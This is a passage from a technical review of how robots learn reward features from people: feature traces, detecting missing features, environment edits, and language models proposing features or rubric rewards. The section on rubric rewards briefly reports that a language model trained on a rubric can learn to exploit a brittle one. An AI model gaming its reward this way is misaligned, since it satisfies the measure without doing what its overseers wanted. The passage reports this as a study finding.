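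The network often failed to learn that distance makes no difference when the cup is empty or the stove is off, although calibrated features are meant for such situations. Fullness and heat varied continuously, so randomly chosen pairs rarely included an empty cup or a cold stove. Choosing the questions more deliberately might solve the problem, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest something like a feature trace within one important context.

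They also ran a study in which 12 people aged 22 to 65 taught their own preferences about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from it. Each participant answered 100 questions about each feature, then inspected four unlabelled versions of the feature, including the original, and rated each from 4 to 28 for how well it matched their preference.

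| Answers used for training | 0 (original feature) | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |

Fifty answers worked about as well as a hundred. The researchers estimate that a hundred questions take eight to ten minutes, so teaching each feature would take roughly five minutes, which most people would probably accept. The contexts in this study had a few distinct levels, and the learned features did not show the weakness seen in the simulations.

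The participants disagreed about details that a designer might have assumed were universal. Only half shared a general preference about sharp utensils, and seven of the 12 shared one about the stove. One wanted the robot's hand to stay further from a hotter stove except when it was holding a spatula. Another wanted the hand to stay outside the same circle around the stove whatever it was carrying. These are personal tastes, so the participants were the right people to judge the results. But the study did not test whether a robot using their features would behave as they wished.

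### Teachers who know the task

The studies tested all three methods on robot arms moving objects over a table, and also tested SIRL on a small grid. None of them selected teachers for their skill at the task. That is reasonable for many household features, since users know better than any professional how close to them a robot may carry hot coffee.

A surgeon teaching a robot how hard it may push an instrument would have to start each trace with a push that is too hard, so she would need to work on a plastic model or in a simulator. The robot would also have to measure force. Similarity questions might suit her better if she recognises a rough movement at once but cannot say what makes it rough. But she would have to answer hundreds of them, and unlike the participants in the SIRL study, she could not share the work with untrained people.

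## Finding the features an expert left out or neglected

Feature traces and similarity questions take up people's time, so a robot should ask for them only when its feature list has a gap. A feature may be absent from the list, as when the designer forgets the laptop. It may also be listed but underspecified, meaning that it matters to the person but the demonstrations provide little evidence of how much. For example, a waiter who is concentrating on keeping the cup level may carry it over the laptop on some runs and around it on others, even though he would hate to spill coffee on the keyboard. Someone has to write or teach an absent feature, while the robot only needs better evidence about the weight of an underspecified one.

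### A poor fit at every β

In the noisily rational model, β measures how consistently a person follows the reward. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate it along with the feature weights in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. If β is low whatever the weights are, they take this as a sign that the feature list is incomplete.

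Suppose the person at the desk takes path B every time. The designer has the right weights on tilt and distance, −2 and −1, but has left out the laptop. Path A then seems to be worth −1.0 instead of −5.0, while B stays at −1.6 and C at −7.5. The table shows how probable B is under each list of features.

| β | Probability of B, full list | Probability of B, no laptop feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
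| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.14 |

With the full list, the probability of B approaches 1 as β grows. Without the laptop feature, it peaks at about 0.42, when β is about 0.35. Raising β from zero increases the probability at first by making C unlikely, but beyond that point it mainly favours A, which is shorter than B and equally level. The model therefore fits someone who always takes B best when β is about 0.35, which implies that she chooses rather carelessly.

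The robot in the experiments did not know the weights either. It kept a probability for each combination of weights and β, and updated these probabilities after every demonstration. Since scaling the weights has the same effect as changing β, the researchers considered only weights whose squares add up to 1, which made different values of β comparable. The robot flags a problem if the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. It can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on.

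Whether the robot flags a missing feature depends on which weights it considers. If it can reward distance, it can explain B perfectly by concluding that the person likes long paths, so β is high and nothing seems to be missing. If it considers only penalties, no weights can make B more than 50% likely, so the robot can detect that a feature is missing.

### Other reasons for a poor fit

A careless demonstrator also produces a low β. With the full list of features and a β of 0.1, someone who shares the person's preferences takes A 31% of the time, B 44% and C 25%. The low β describes her accurately and isn't caused by a missing feature.

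The pattern of choices can help distinguish a careless person, whose paths are scattered, from someone with an unlisted concern, who keeps making the same apparent mistake. Without the laptop feature, ten Bs in a row have a probability of only about 1 in 5,400, even at the best-fitting β. But a designer can't see this from β alone, because its best-fitting value is 0.35 after either one B or ten. A designer who gets a low β should therefore also look at the paths.

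Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations each gave the right weights and a high β on their own. Two people came too close to the laptop. All 12 demonstrations together still gave the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration. When participants instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every set of weights, because distance from the person was not on the list.

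The check was less reliable when the researchers changed the starting position. Some participants' paths then avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. As with the window in the cup example, a correlated feature hid the missing one. Other participants took the shortest route around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced a low β. Varied demonstrations are therefore more likely to reveal a missing feature.

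A low β can also mean that a listed feature has the wrong formula. In another test, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the list included a feature for this. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the ideal path lowered the cup at once and then moved it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which is a sensible reading of the instruction, but the robot treated this as noise. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the feature clearly.

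Longer feature lists make a missing feature harder to detect, because some combination of weights will nearly explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot may then mistake the missing feature for slight noise until it has received much more input. This is a drawback of the otherwise reasonable advice to keep every plausible feature.

### Pushes that the listed features cannot explain

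A person may also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's list of features doesn't include distance from people, but the push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the arm lower.

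To avoid this, the robot compares her push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

β = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and the double bars stand for the strength of a push. Suppose a downward push of 3 units would have been enough. If she pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, the squared strengths differ by 10 − 9 = 1. If she pushes 3 down and 4 sideways, they differ by 25 − 9 = 16, so β is 16 times smaller. So much wasted effort suggests that she wasn't trying to lower the arm. The less likely it is that the push concerned a listed feature, the less the robot changes the weights. It estimates this likelihood from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.

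Twelve people tried the method on a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the feature they were correcting was missing from the robot's list, the robot's behaviour ended up closer to what they had tried to teach than if it had learned from every push. There was no significant difference when the feature was on the list. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but didn't rate the robot as better at completing or understanding the task. This is unsurprising, because the check stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't provide the right one. In FERL, a check like this prompts the robot to ask for feature traces.

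### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even when a robot has detected that a feature is missing, a push reveals little about which one. Dragging the arm away from the laptop, for example, also lengthens the path and may bring the cup closer to the window. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests letting the person rearrange the objects around the robot instead, while it repeats the same movement, until she finds the movement acceptable.

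Suppose the arm keeps following path A and the person slides the laptop out from under it. The cup still travels one metre, stays level and spends no time beside the window, but its time above the laptop falls from four seconds to zero. Path length and the window cannot explain her edit, although either could have explained why she chose B on the original desk.

Their method, FERRET, extends feature traces to objects. The laptop starts under the cup and moves away, and a network learns a feature whose value falls as the laptop moves. In the version that worked most consistently, the network receives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the hand right.

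In one test, a second cup that didn't matter stood beside the laptop. When the researchers moved only the arm, every network learned to avoid the whole area where the two objects had been. When they moved only the laptop, the version with relative positions learned a feature close to the intended one. Two other networks, which had to work out the relations between objects for themselves, learned to avoid too wide an area. But in another test, where the laptop mattered only if the robot was carrying an open cup, those two networks correctly learned that the robot hardly needed to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed.

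Ngui and colleagues created all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study. They also entered by hand whether each cup was open, so a designer still had to realise that this might matter. An edit shows which object the person cares about more reliably than it shows why. Sliding the laptop away from the arm might also move it away from a glass of water, and the edit would not show which distance the person cared about. Some objects, such as windows, can't be moved, so a person can't use this kind of edit to show that they matter.

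### Neglecting one feature while attending to others

A person can be careful about some features and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own β:

P(ξ) = exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + β_kw_kφ_k(ξ)) / Z

Suppose the person still cares about the laptop as much as before but pays no attention to it while guiding the arm. The laptop's β is then 0, and the other features' β values are 1. She takes A with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.35, the same probabilities as someone who cares about tilt and distance but not about the laptop. An ordinary learner can fit her behaviour perfectly with a laptop weight of zero. More demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish the two cases, because behaviour depends only on the product of a feature's β and its weight.

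Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the cup spends 0, 4, 1 and 3 seconds above the laptop in four demonstrations, the variance is 3.3. If it is tilted for 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2 seconds, the variance is only 0.013, which suggests that the person was controlling the tilt.

These two numbers aren't directly comparable, since some features vary a lot even when people attend to them. The researchers simulate demonstrators for every possible subset of features a person could attend to. For each feature, this gives two distributions, one for its variance when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when she doesn't. If a variance of 3.3 is ten times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it, observing that variance multiplies the odds that the real demonstrator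 ignored the laptop by ten.

The program combines this evidence to find the most probable set of neglected features. Four features have 16 possible subsets and twenty have more than a million, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

High variance may mean that the person neglected a feature or that she doesn't care about it, so the robot tells her which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. For the original demonstrations, the learner sets β low for laptop distance and high for every other feature. It reverses these values for the new ones. If the person tilts the cup while showing the robot how to avoid the laptop, the learner largely disregards the tilt.

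This test would miss one kind of underspecified feature. If the laptop always stands at the far end of the desk, the time spent above it is zero in every demonstration. The variance is therefore also zero, and the feature looks carefully controlled even though nobody had to control it.

In simulation, the robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five new demonstrations. Asking about the features with suspicious variance generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features, but the advantage depended on which feature was neglected. When it was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good in other respects also tended to stay low.

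### What naming the feature achieved

Twelve people tested the questions on a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each gave new demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved. The average change was +0.021 after hearing about the uncertain feature, −0.018 without guidance and −0.016 after watching the robot. The gain was significantly better than the other two results but small, since 1 on this scale is the whole range of true rewards among the test paths.

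The new weighting accounts for much of the gain. When the learner gave all the demonstrations the same β values, demonstrations with explanations changed the reward by −0.017, about as much as the others. When it used the new weighting in all three conditions, they did not differ significantly. The researchers argue that only an explanation justifies the weighting, because without one the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. That is fair, but it means the explanation helped mainly by showing how to interpret the demonstrations.

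After hearing the explanation, most people reported concentrating on the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly than before. When they had only watched the robot, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. Their average distance from the named object hardly changed, however, partly because they understood the request in two ways. Some took "distance to the laptop" to mean a safe working distance and came closer than they had without the explanation, while others stayed as far away as possible. A designer who tries to turn "comfortable distance" into a formula faces the same ambiguity.

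Participants also had help that a real user would lack. The researchers told them all four objectives at the start and repeated them before each condition, and the robot always named the feature that the earlier demonstrations had neglected. The study therefore tests whether naming a feature directs people's attention to it, but not whether the robot can identify the right feature from a real person's demonstrations or whether its question would remind someone of a concern she had forgotten. The explanations did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred them.

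### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Someone who struggled to show a feature the first time may struggle again. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons between pairs of paths.

The robot first decides how much of what it inferred from the demonstrations to keep. It divides the features into three groups and gives each a different prior, meaning its belief about the weights before the comparisons begin. If the person was consistent about tilt in the demonstrations, the robot keeps its estimate of that weight. If the person neglected the laptop, it discards the estimate and treats a wide range of weights as equally plausible. If a feature seems irrelevant, such as distance from an apple on the table, it assumes a weight near zero. Without these separate priors, the robot would use its first questions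 to correct a mistaken belief that the person doesn't care about the laptop.

The robot then chooses the comparison whose answer it expects to be most informative. Because it is now uncertain mainly about the laptop, it tends to choose paths that differ in how long they pass over it. If the weight on distance is known to be −1 and the person prefers B to A, the laptop's weight must be below −0.15. If she also prefers a level path of 1.3 metres that passes over the laptop's corner for 0.2 seconds to B, the weight must be above −1.5, since a heavier penalty would outweigh the 0.3 metres saved. If she answers without error, the two comparisons therefore place the weight between −1.5 and −0.15.

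In two simulated worlds with one or two neglected features, the reward with this prior was on average 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than with a standard method that kept the original estimates. The largest difference, 30.8%, came after four questions in one configuration, where the neglected features were the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at her. A version that only set irrelevant weights near zero helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. If the diagnosis is wrong, however, the robot discards a good estimate and has to learn it again.

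The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when she compares the paths. This makes her answers more informative about the neglected feature but less informative about trade-offs. If she considers only the laptop, she will choose B over the path that clips the corner, even though she would accept the brief risk to save 0.3 metres. In the simulations, rewards learned from such answers improved quickly but then levelled off or declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but have not tested this.

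They did test explanations with 12 people, who answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under every combination of old or new prior and with or without an explanation. The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both improved it more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. One participant still wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, which is the trade-off the robot needs to learn about.

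Again, the researchers did not test the diagnosis. They supplied the correct division of the features, told participants the four objectives, and used a simulated person to give the original demonstrations. Making comparisons was much less physically demanding than guiding an arm had been for participants in the earlier study, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

A trial with a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen showed that the formula for a feature still matters. The stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well. Questions about that feature would improve its weight but would not change the point from which it measures distance.

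### Asking about a feature that is not on the list

Both methods by Merker and colleagues start from a list of candidate features and assume that it includes the neglected one. If the person's sleeve is not on the list, the program never measures how the distance to it varies, and the robot cannot ask about it.

A missing feature can even lead the robot to ask about the wrong one. Suppose the robot has no feature for distance from the arm of the person at the desk. She moves her arm between demonstrations, and the waiter carries the cup over the corner of the laptop whenever her sleeve is in the way. The time above the laptop varies, so the robot reports uncertainty about the laptop. The waiter then demonstrates some paths well clear of it, and the robot learns to penalise time above the laptop more heavily. The next time her arm is in the way, the robot will keep the cup away from the laptop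 by passing close to her sleeve.

A separate β for each feature lets the learner attribute the waiter's detours to carelessness about the laptop, whereas a single β for all features might have fitted them poorly enough to flag a problem. A designer could therefore check the overall fit before the robot asks about individual features, and let the waiter reply that the laptop was not the reason.

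## Using language models to turn experts' words into features

The waiter may never think to mention the person's sleeve. A language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce more text, might suggest it, because people have written a lot about hot coffee, sleeves and laptops. It can also write code, so the designer might not have to turn the waiter's words into a formula.

A language model could supply common sense that nobody stated, select the relevant features from an existing list, or write code for a named feature. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a model may correctly propose distance to a laptop as a feature and then write code that measures it from the wrong point.

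### Selecting from a list

The least demanding use of a language model is to select from features that people have already written. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying does this by having a model drop features that seem irrelevant to the task. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot receives demonstrations and an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop, and a language model marks which elements of the robot's state the instruction makes relevant. The tests used simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which allows 242 combinations if nobody ignores all five. Rewards learned with these marks picked the better of two paths at least as often as rewards learned by a method that used the instructions without marks. However, the marks can be wrong, and deleting a relevant element does the same damage as forgetting to include it.

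*medR* (2026) uses a language model to select measurements from hospital records. The model receives a statistical summary of each candidate measurement, including how often its value is missing and how closely it is associated with patients' deaths. It then chooses a fixed number of measurements and gives a reason for each. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the measurements that the model chooses in enough of the runs, and ask clinicians to check both the choices and the reasons. Repetition filters out choices the model makes by chance, but not mistakes it makes every time, so the clinicians' check is still necessary.

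Part of this job needs no language model. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses causal relationships to shorten a list of features. Suppose a spill depends only on tilt, sudden movement and how full the cup is. The list can then leave out spills as long as it includes all three. If the designer knows what causes what and how hard each variable is to measure, a standard algorithm can find the list that is easiest to measure and still covers everything on the original. Shi and Knox suggest that experts could supply the causes, which may suit the waiter better than writing formulas.

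A language model can also turn an expert's words into weights for existing features, rather than into new features. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a driver corrects a partly automated car and explains why. The model proposes a change to the weight of every feature on a fixed list, which covers speed, lane position, leaving the road, and distance to cones, cars and puddles. If the driver says she swerved to avoid a dog, the model can only propose changes to those six weights and can't add a feature for distance to dogs.

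### Proposing features and fitting weights in turn

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model's common sense and ability to write code with IRL. Its method, ALGAE, alternates between a language model that proposes features and a learner that fits their weights. Suppose the robot's feature list contains tilt and distance, the learner can only penalise them, and the person demonstrates path B, which goes around the laptop.

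The learner fits the two weights, and the robot plans its best path under them, path A, which goes straight over the laptop. The program then sends GPT-4o the raw numbers for both paths, with the demonstration labelled correct and A labelled incorrect. The prompt also includes a description of the task, the positions of the objects and the existing features, and requests one more feature that explains what the demonstration did better. GPT-4o might return horizontal distance to the laptop. A second prompt requests code that computes this feature from the raw state.

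The learner adds the new feature, refits all the weights by maximum entropy IRL, and plans a new path. If that path is close enough to the demonstration, the loop stops. Otherwise, the program sends the new pair of paths to the model and prompts it for another feature. The model therefore receives the misfit as a path that went wrong, which Peng and colleagues expect it to interpret more easily than a list of weights.

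The ALGAE experiments used small grids, a simulated robot arm carrying a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, and a real four-legged robot with an arm. The table shows results for the simulated arm when it had to reach a new destination. A score of 1 means the best possible path under the true reward and 0 means the worst.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once, IRL fits weights | Model writes features and weights | IRL on the raw state | Random path |
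|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

IRL on the raw state, with 97 numbers per moment, did no better than choosing paths at random. It did better with features from a language model, even when the model had seen no demonstrations, so the model's common sense helped. But Peng and colleagues found that many of the features it proposed were irrelevant. Comparing a good path with a bad one helps the model mention the laptop and leave out the rest.

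On the grids, ALGAE scored at least 0.99, while the two methods without the comparison scored between 0.72 and 0.90. Its advantage over the model that wrote both features and weights was larger on the real robot than in simulation, because the real rooms contained more clutter and the model proposed features for irrelevant objects. That model did as well as ALGAE on distance to the person, both with a new destination and when the person stood somewhere else, although the paper claims that ALGAE outperforms the alternatives on every feature. Each result averages only three runs, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

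The researchers also gave the model a lot of help. In the prompt for the robot arm, they listed only a person, a laptop and a tabletop, described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, and asked for an answer based on visible objects. With so few candidates, a sensible guess had a fair chance of being right. They also asked for a feature that code could compute from the robot's position, which steered the model away from features such as slowing down before a turn.

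The program decided when to stop by measuring the difference between the two paths using the true features, which a real robot would not have. Peng and colleagues note that a person should ideally make this judgement, and they leave testing that to future work.

The loop can also stop too soon for a more basic reason. If the learner is allowed to reward distance as well as penalise it, it can explain path B by inferring that the person likes long paths. The robot's own path then matches the demonstration, so the program never requests the missing laptop feature.

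### Features or complete rewards

This division of work assumes that models are better at naming features than at weighting them. The table gives little support for that assumption, since the model that chose its own weights did about as well as the one whose weights came from IRL. Two larger studies support it more strongly.

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, give GPT-4o the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. The model writes a set of features as code, and IRL fits their weights. The program then gives the model each feature's total in the demonstration and in the robot's learned behaviour, and the model uses the differences to revise the features. For example, if the robot's average height was 0.5 in the demonstration but 0.2 in its learned behaviour, the model might add a feature for standing upright.

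Chen and colleagues compared ELEMENTAL with EUREKA, in which a model writes the complete reward from a description. They used nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robotic hand. ELEMENTAL scored higher on eight of them, and 42.3% higher on average. Each score was the best of three runs, which overstates how well both methods typically perform. The demonstrations came from trained programs. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first drafts ran without errors, compared with fewer than half of EUREKA's, though code that runs can still measure the wrong thing.

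The revisions raised the score from 0.02 to 22.97 on one of the robotic hands, and from zero to 0.36 on a task that required opening a cabinet. First drafts were evidently often poor, and comparing feature totals helped the model repair them without human input. However, the process took an average of 168 minutes of computing time per task, compared with 68 for EUREKA.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that fits the weights from comparisons instead of demonstrations. One copy of a language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task and what can be measured from the available data, then write a few features as code, each with a plausible range. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in a critical condition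 and the strictness of the lockdown. EARS then generates hypothetical outcomes by drawing feature values from these ranges, collects judgments about which of two outcomes is better, and fits the weights to those judgments. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, each with two different true rewards. In one test, they gave Gemini 3 a written description of the objectives and had it either write the reward directly or answer EARS's comparisons. They scored the rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

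For an insulin reward that put health first, writing the reward directly scored 0.27 from a description a careful person might produce, and 0.21 from a far more detailed description based on the code of the true reward. EARS scored 0.85 and 0.84 from the same two descriptions. The model could evidently use the text to pick the better of two outcomes, but not to write one formula with the right trade-offs.

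EARS did not always score higher than direct writing. On the traffic reward that only favoured high average speed, direct writing from the detailed description scored a perfect 1.00 and EARS scored 0.97. That reward has one concern, so there are few weights to get wrong. EARS also did worse on the other traffic reward when the description was realistic. None of these tests had people compare outcomes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether experts could judge invented outcomes that may be physically impossible.

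A language model can write a complete reward more successfully if its drafts are repeatedly corrected using demonstrations. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a model write several reward programs from demonstrations, without a description of the task. A search scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from other states, gives the model the code and the program's mistakes to revise, and keeps the best revisions. In a set of grid-world tasks, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL, a neural-network method, used 2,000. A single GRACE reward covering many tasks led to success 92% of the time, compared with 31% for GAIL.

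Most of these tasks had one clear goal, such as reaching a red ball, so they barely test how the method would weigh tilting a cup against endangering a laptop. GRACE also struggled with a simulated humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the model has difficulty reasoning over long lists of numbers, and the ALGAE tests represent the state of the robot arm as a list of this kind.

### Scoring criteria in words

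Experts can avoid formulas altogether if a language model does the measuring. This is common in the training and testing of language models themselves, where experts write rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. A criterion for medical advice might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Another model reads the answer and judges whether it meets each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting reward for an answer y to a question x as

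r(x, y) = w₁s(c₁, x, y) + w₂s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K s(c_K, x, y)

where s is the score on criterion c and w is its weight. This is the linear reward again, with each criterion serving as a feature in words and the judging model as the measuring device.

The largest example comes from medicine. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians in 60 countries to test models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria the physicians created. The physicians could describe a good answer, though they probably couldn't have written functions that recognise one in raw text.

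When experts such as physicians set the weights as well as the criteria, the method is not IRL, because they state the whole reward themselves and nobody infers it from what they do. They may still misreport weights or forget considerations, and there are no demonstrations to correct these errors.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes a method closer to inference, in which experts grade a fixed number of examples and researchers turn those grades into a rubric of named, weighted criteria. They use the rubric for training only if it ranks good examples above weaker ones, as the experts did, and its scores agree with human judgements on held-out examples. A designer can trace a low reward to a particular criterion and correct that criterion. The experts also periodically grade new examples to check whether the rubric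 fits later cases as well as the original sample. However, the pilot used a general rubric, so it did not test whether this procedure captures specialists' knowledge.

A language model trained with a rubric as its reward can learn to score higher on that rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small language model on prompts that each had about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. On 81 held-out prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers used those same prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model, so the true gain is probably smaller. A higher rubric score also doesn't prove that experts would prefer the new answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* warns that a model can learn to exploit a brittle rubric, much as a robot arm can exploit a badly written distance feature.

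Adding up points can also give very different answers the same score. Suppose advice to call an ambulance is worth five points, a clear explanation three and a kind tone two. An answer that contains only the advice scores five, and so does a clear, kind answer that omits it. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed points hide such differences and don't reflect how well each criterion separates the answers being compared. They instead treat the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of one underlying quality, as exam designers do when some questions reveal more about a student than others. Across four sets of tasks, this improved the average criterion score by 1.7 points over a standard training method.

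Their approach makes sense if the criteria are all signs of the same quality. If the expert wants what each criterion describes for its own sake, equal totals may reflect a deliberate trade-off, like the person's willingness to travel two extra metres to avoid a second of tilt. But no physician would accept a kind tone in place of calling an ambulance. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third, a weakness that doesn't show in average scores. A designer who wants a model to be reliable in emergencies may therefore need a rule that points from other criteria can't outweigh.

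### Assumptions in a plausible formula

The problem of formalisation remains when a language model writes the feature. If the waiter says "keep the cup a comfortable distance from the laptop", a model can produce working code in seconds, but it has to choose the threshold, the reference point and the shape of the curve because the sentence doesn't specify them.

The inputs can influence those choices without anyone noticing. In ALGAE's tests, the scene description gave the laptop's centre but not its size. A model that computes distance from those numbers will measure from the centre and treat a cup near the laptop's edge as safer than it is. ALGAE's loop may not correct this, because it adds new features but leaves the old ones unchanged. The model might next propose an unnecessary feature that happens to improve the fit. ELEMENTAL avoids this by letting the model rewrite its features when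 the totals differ.

Comparisons of invented outcomes can miss similar errors. EARS describes an outcome by its feature values, so it might ask the waiter about a cup that stays 0.30 m from the laptop. He will naturally assume the distance is measured from the laptop's edge. If the code measures it from the centre, his answers may still produce sensible weights. The designer would have to show him actual paths to uncover the difference.

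People write questionable formulas too. Shi and Knox give an example in which collision avoidance is measured by peak acceleration, or by how abruptly acceleration changes. This would detect most crashes, but it would also penalise a car for braking hard to save a pedestrian. They recommend using several measures when a machine could exploit a single one. A language model could help by suggesting alternatives, and the code it writes is easier to inspect than a neural network.

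In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) also have the language model query the person directly when it is uncertain about what she wants. They tested the method in simulation, in a user study and on a real robot. This is a good way to resolve an ambiguity that the model detects, but the model has no basis for a question about the laptop's reference point if it treats the centre as the obvious choice.

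### Specialist knowledge that the model lacks

Peng, Li and colleagues state that ALGAE works only where the model's priors match the desired behaviour. Most adults could have given the same advice on their tasks, which involved lava, stoves, coffee and watering plants. None of these tasks resembles the baker's twist, which the engineers at Matsushita could not have found in a general description of kneading. A model might still detect such a movement if given recordings of good and bad kneading side by side, but none of these studies tried anything similar.

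*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compares language models with human raters at predicting how participants in digital health studies would respond to different actions. The best models were about as accurate as the raters, who were also guessing. But between 40 and 200 real observations of each action were enough to produce more accurate predictions than any model or rater. The study tested predictions of behaviour, not features, so it is only indirect evidence about what models lack. It suggests that a model can replace an outsider's guess more easily than it can replace data from the field.

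Tests on familiar tasks can also overstate a model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had memorised published rewards for their simulated robots, so they altered a task in which a four-legged robot runs forwards, making it run backwards instead. EUREKA's score fell from 6.88 to 5.62, whereas ELEMENTAL's rose from 8.49 to 9.30. Demonstrations therefore seem to reduce reliance on memory somewhat. Both ALGAE and ELEMENTAL used GPT-4o, and newer models may have considerably more knowledge of specialised work. But they still cannot learn tacit knowledge from text, because nobody has written it down.

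An expert can supply some of the missing knowledge in words. The insulin results show that even an unrealistically detailed description may not be enough if the model has to turn it into a complete reward. Having the model use the description to compare outcomes worked much better. That still requires a description that contains the expert's real concerns, and the researchers generated theirs from the true reward instead of asking a doctor.

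### Recognising a mistake

People generally recognise a relevant concern more easily than they recall it, so reviewing a model's proposals should be easier for the waiter than writing a list. But the proposals are written in confident, readable prose, and the reason given for a feature can be persuasive even if the feature is useless. The clinicians who check the choices in *medR* have to judge whether each reason is true of their patients, which takes the same expertise that the designer hoped to rely on less.

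*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) shows how much such supervision can matter. A language model repeatedly wrote and revised rewards for a car-racing game. With human feedback, all ten runs produced a valid agent. When the model supplied the feedback itself, only three did, probably because the other agents spent too long colliding or off the track. Yet one run without human feedback produced an agent that outperformed GT Sophy, a strong existing racing agent, which suggests that the model could write an excellent reward but was bad at evaluating its own rewards.

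The people giving feedback did not have to write the reward. A waiter could similarly use his knowledge without reading any code, by watching the arm and saying when it does something wrong, but he can only judge the scenes he sees. A feature that measures distance from the centre of the laptop will look safe on any desk where the arm has plenty of room, so the designer should also show him a desk where the only short route passes close to the laptop's edge.
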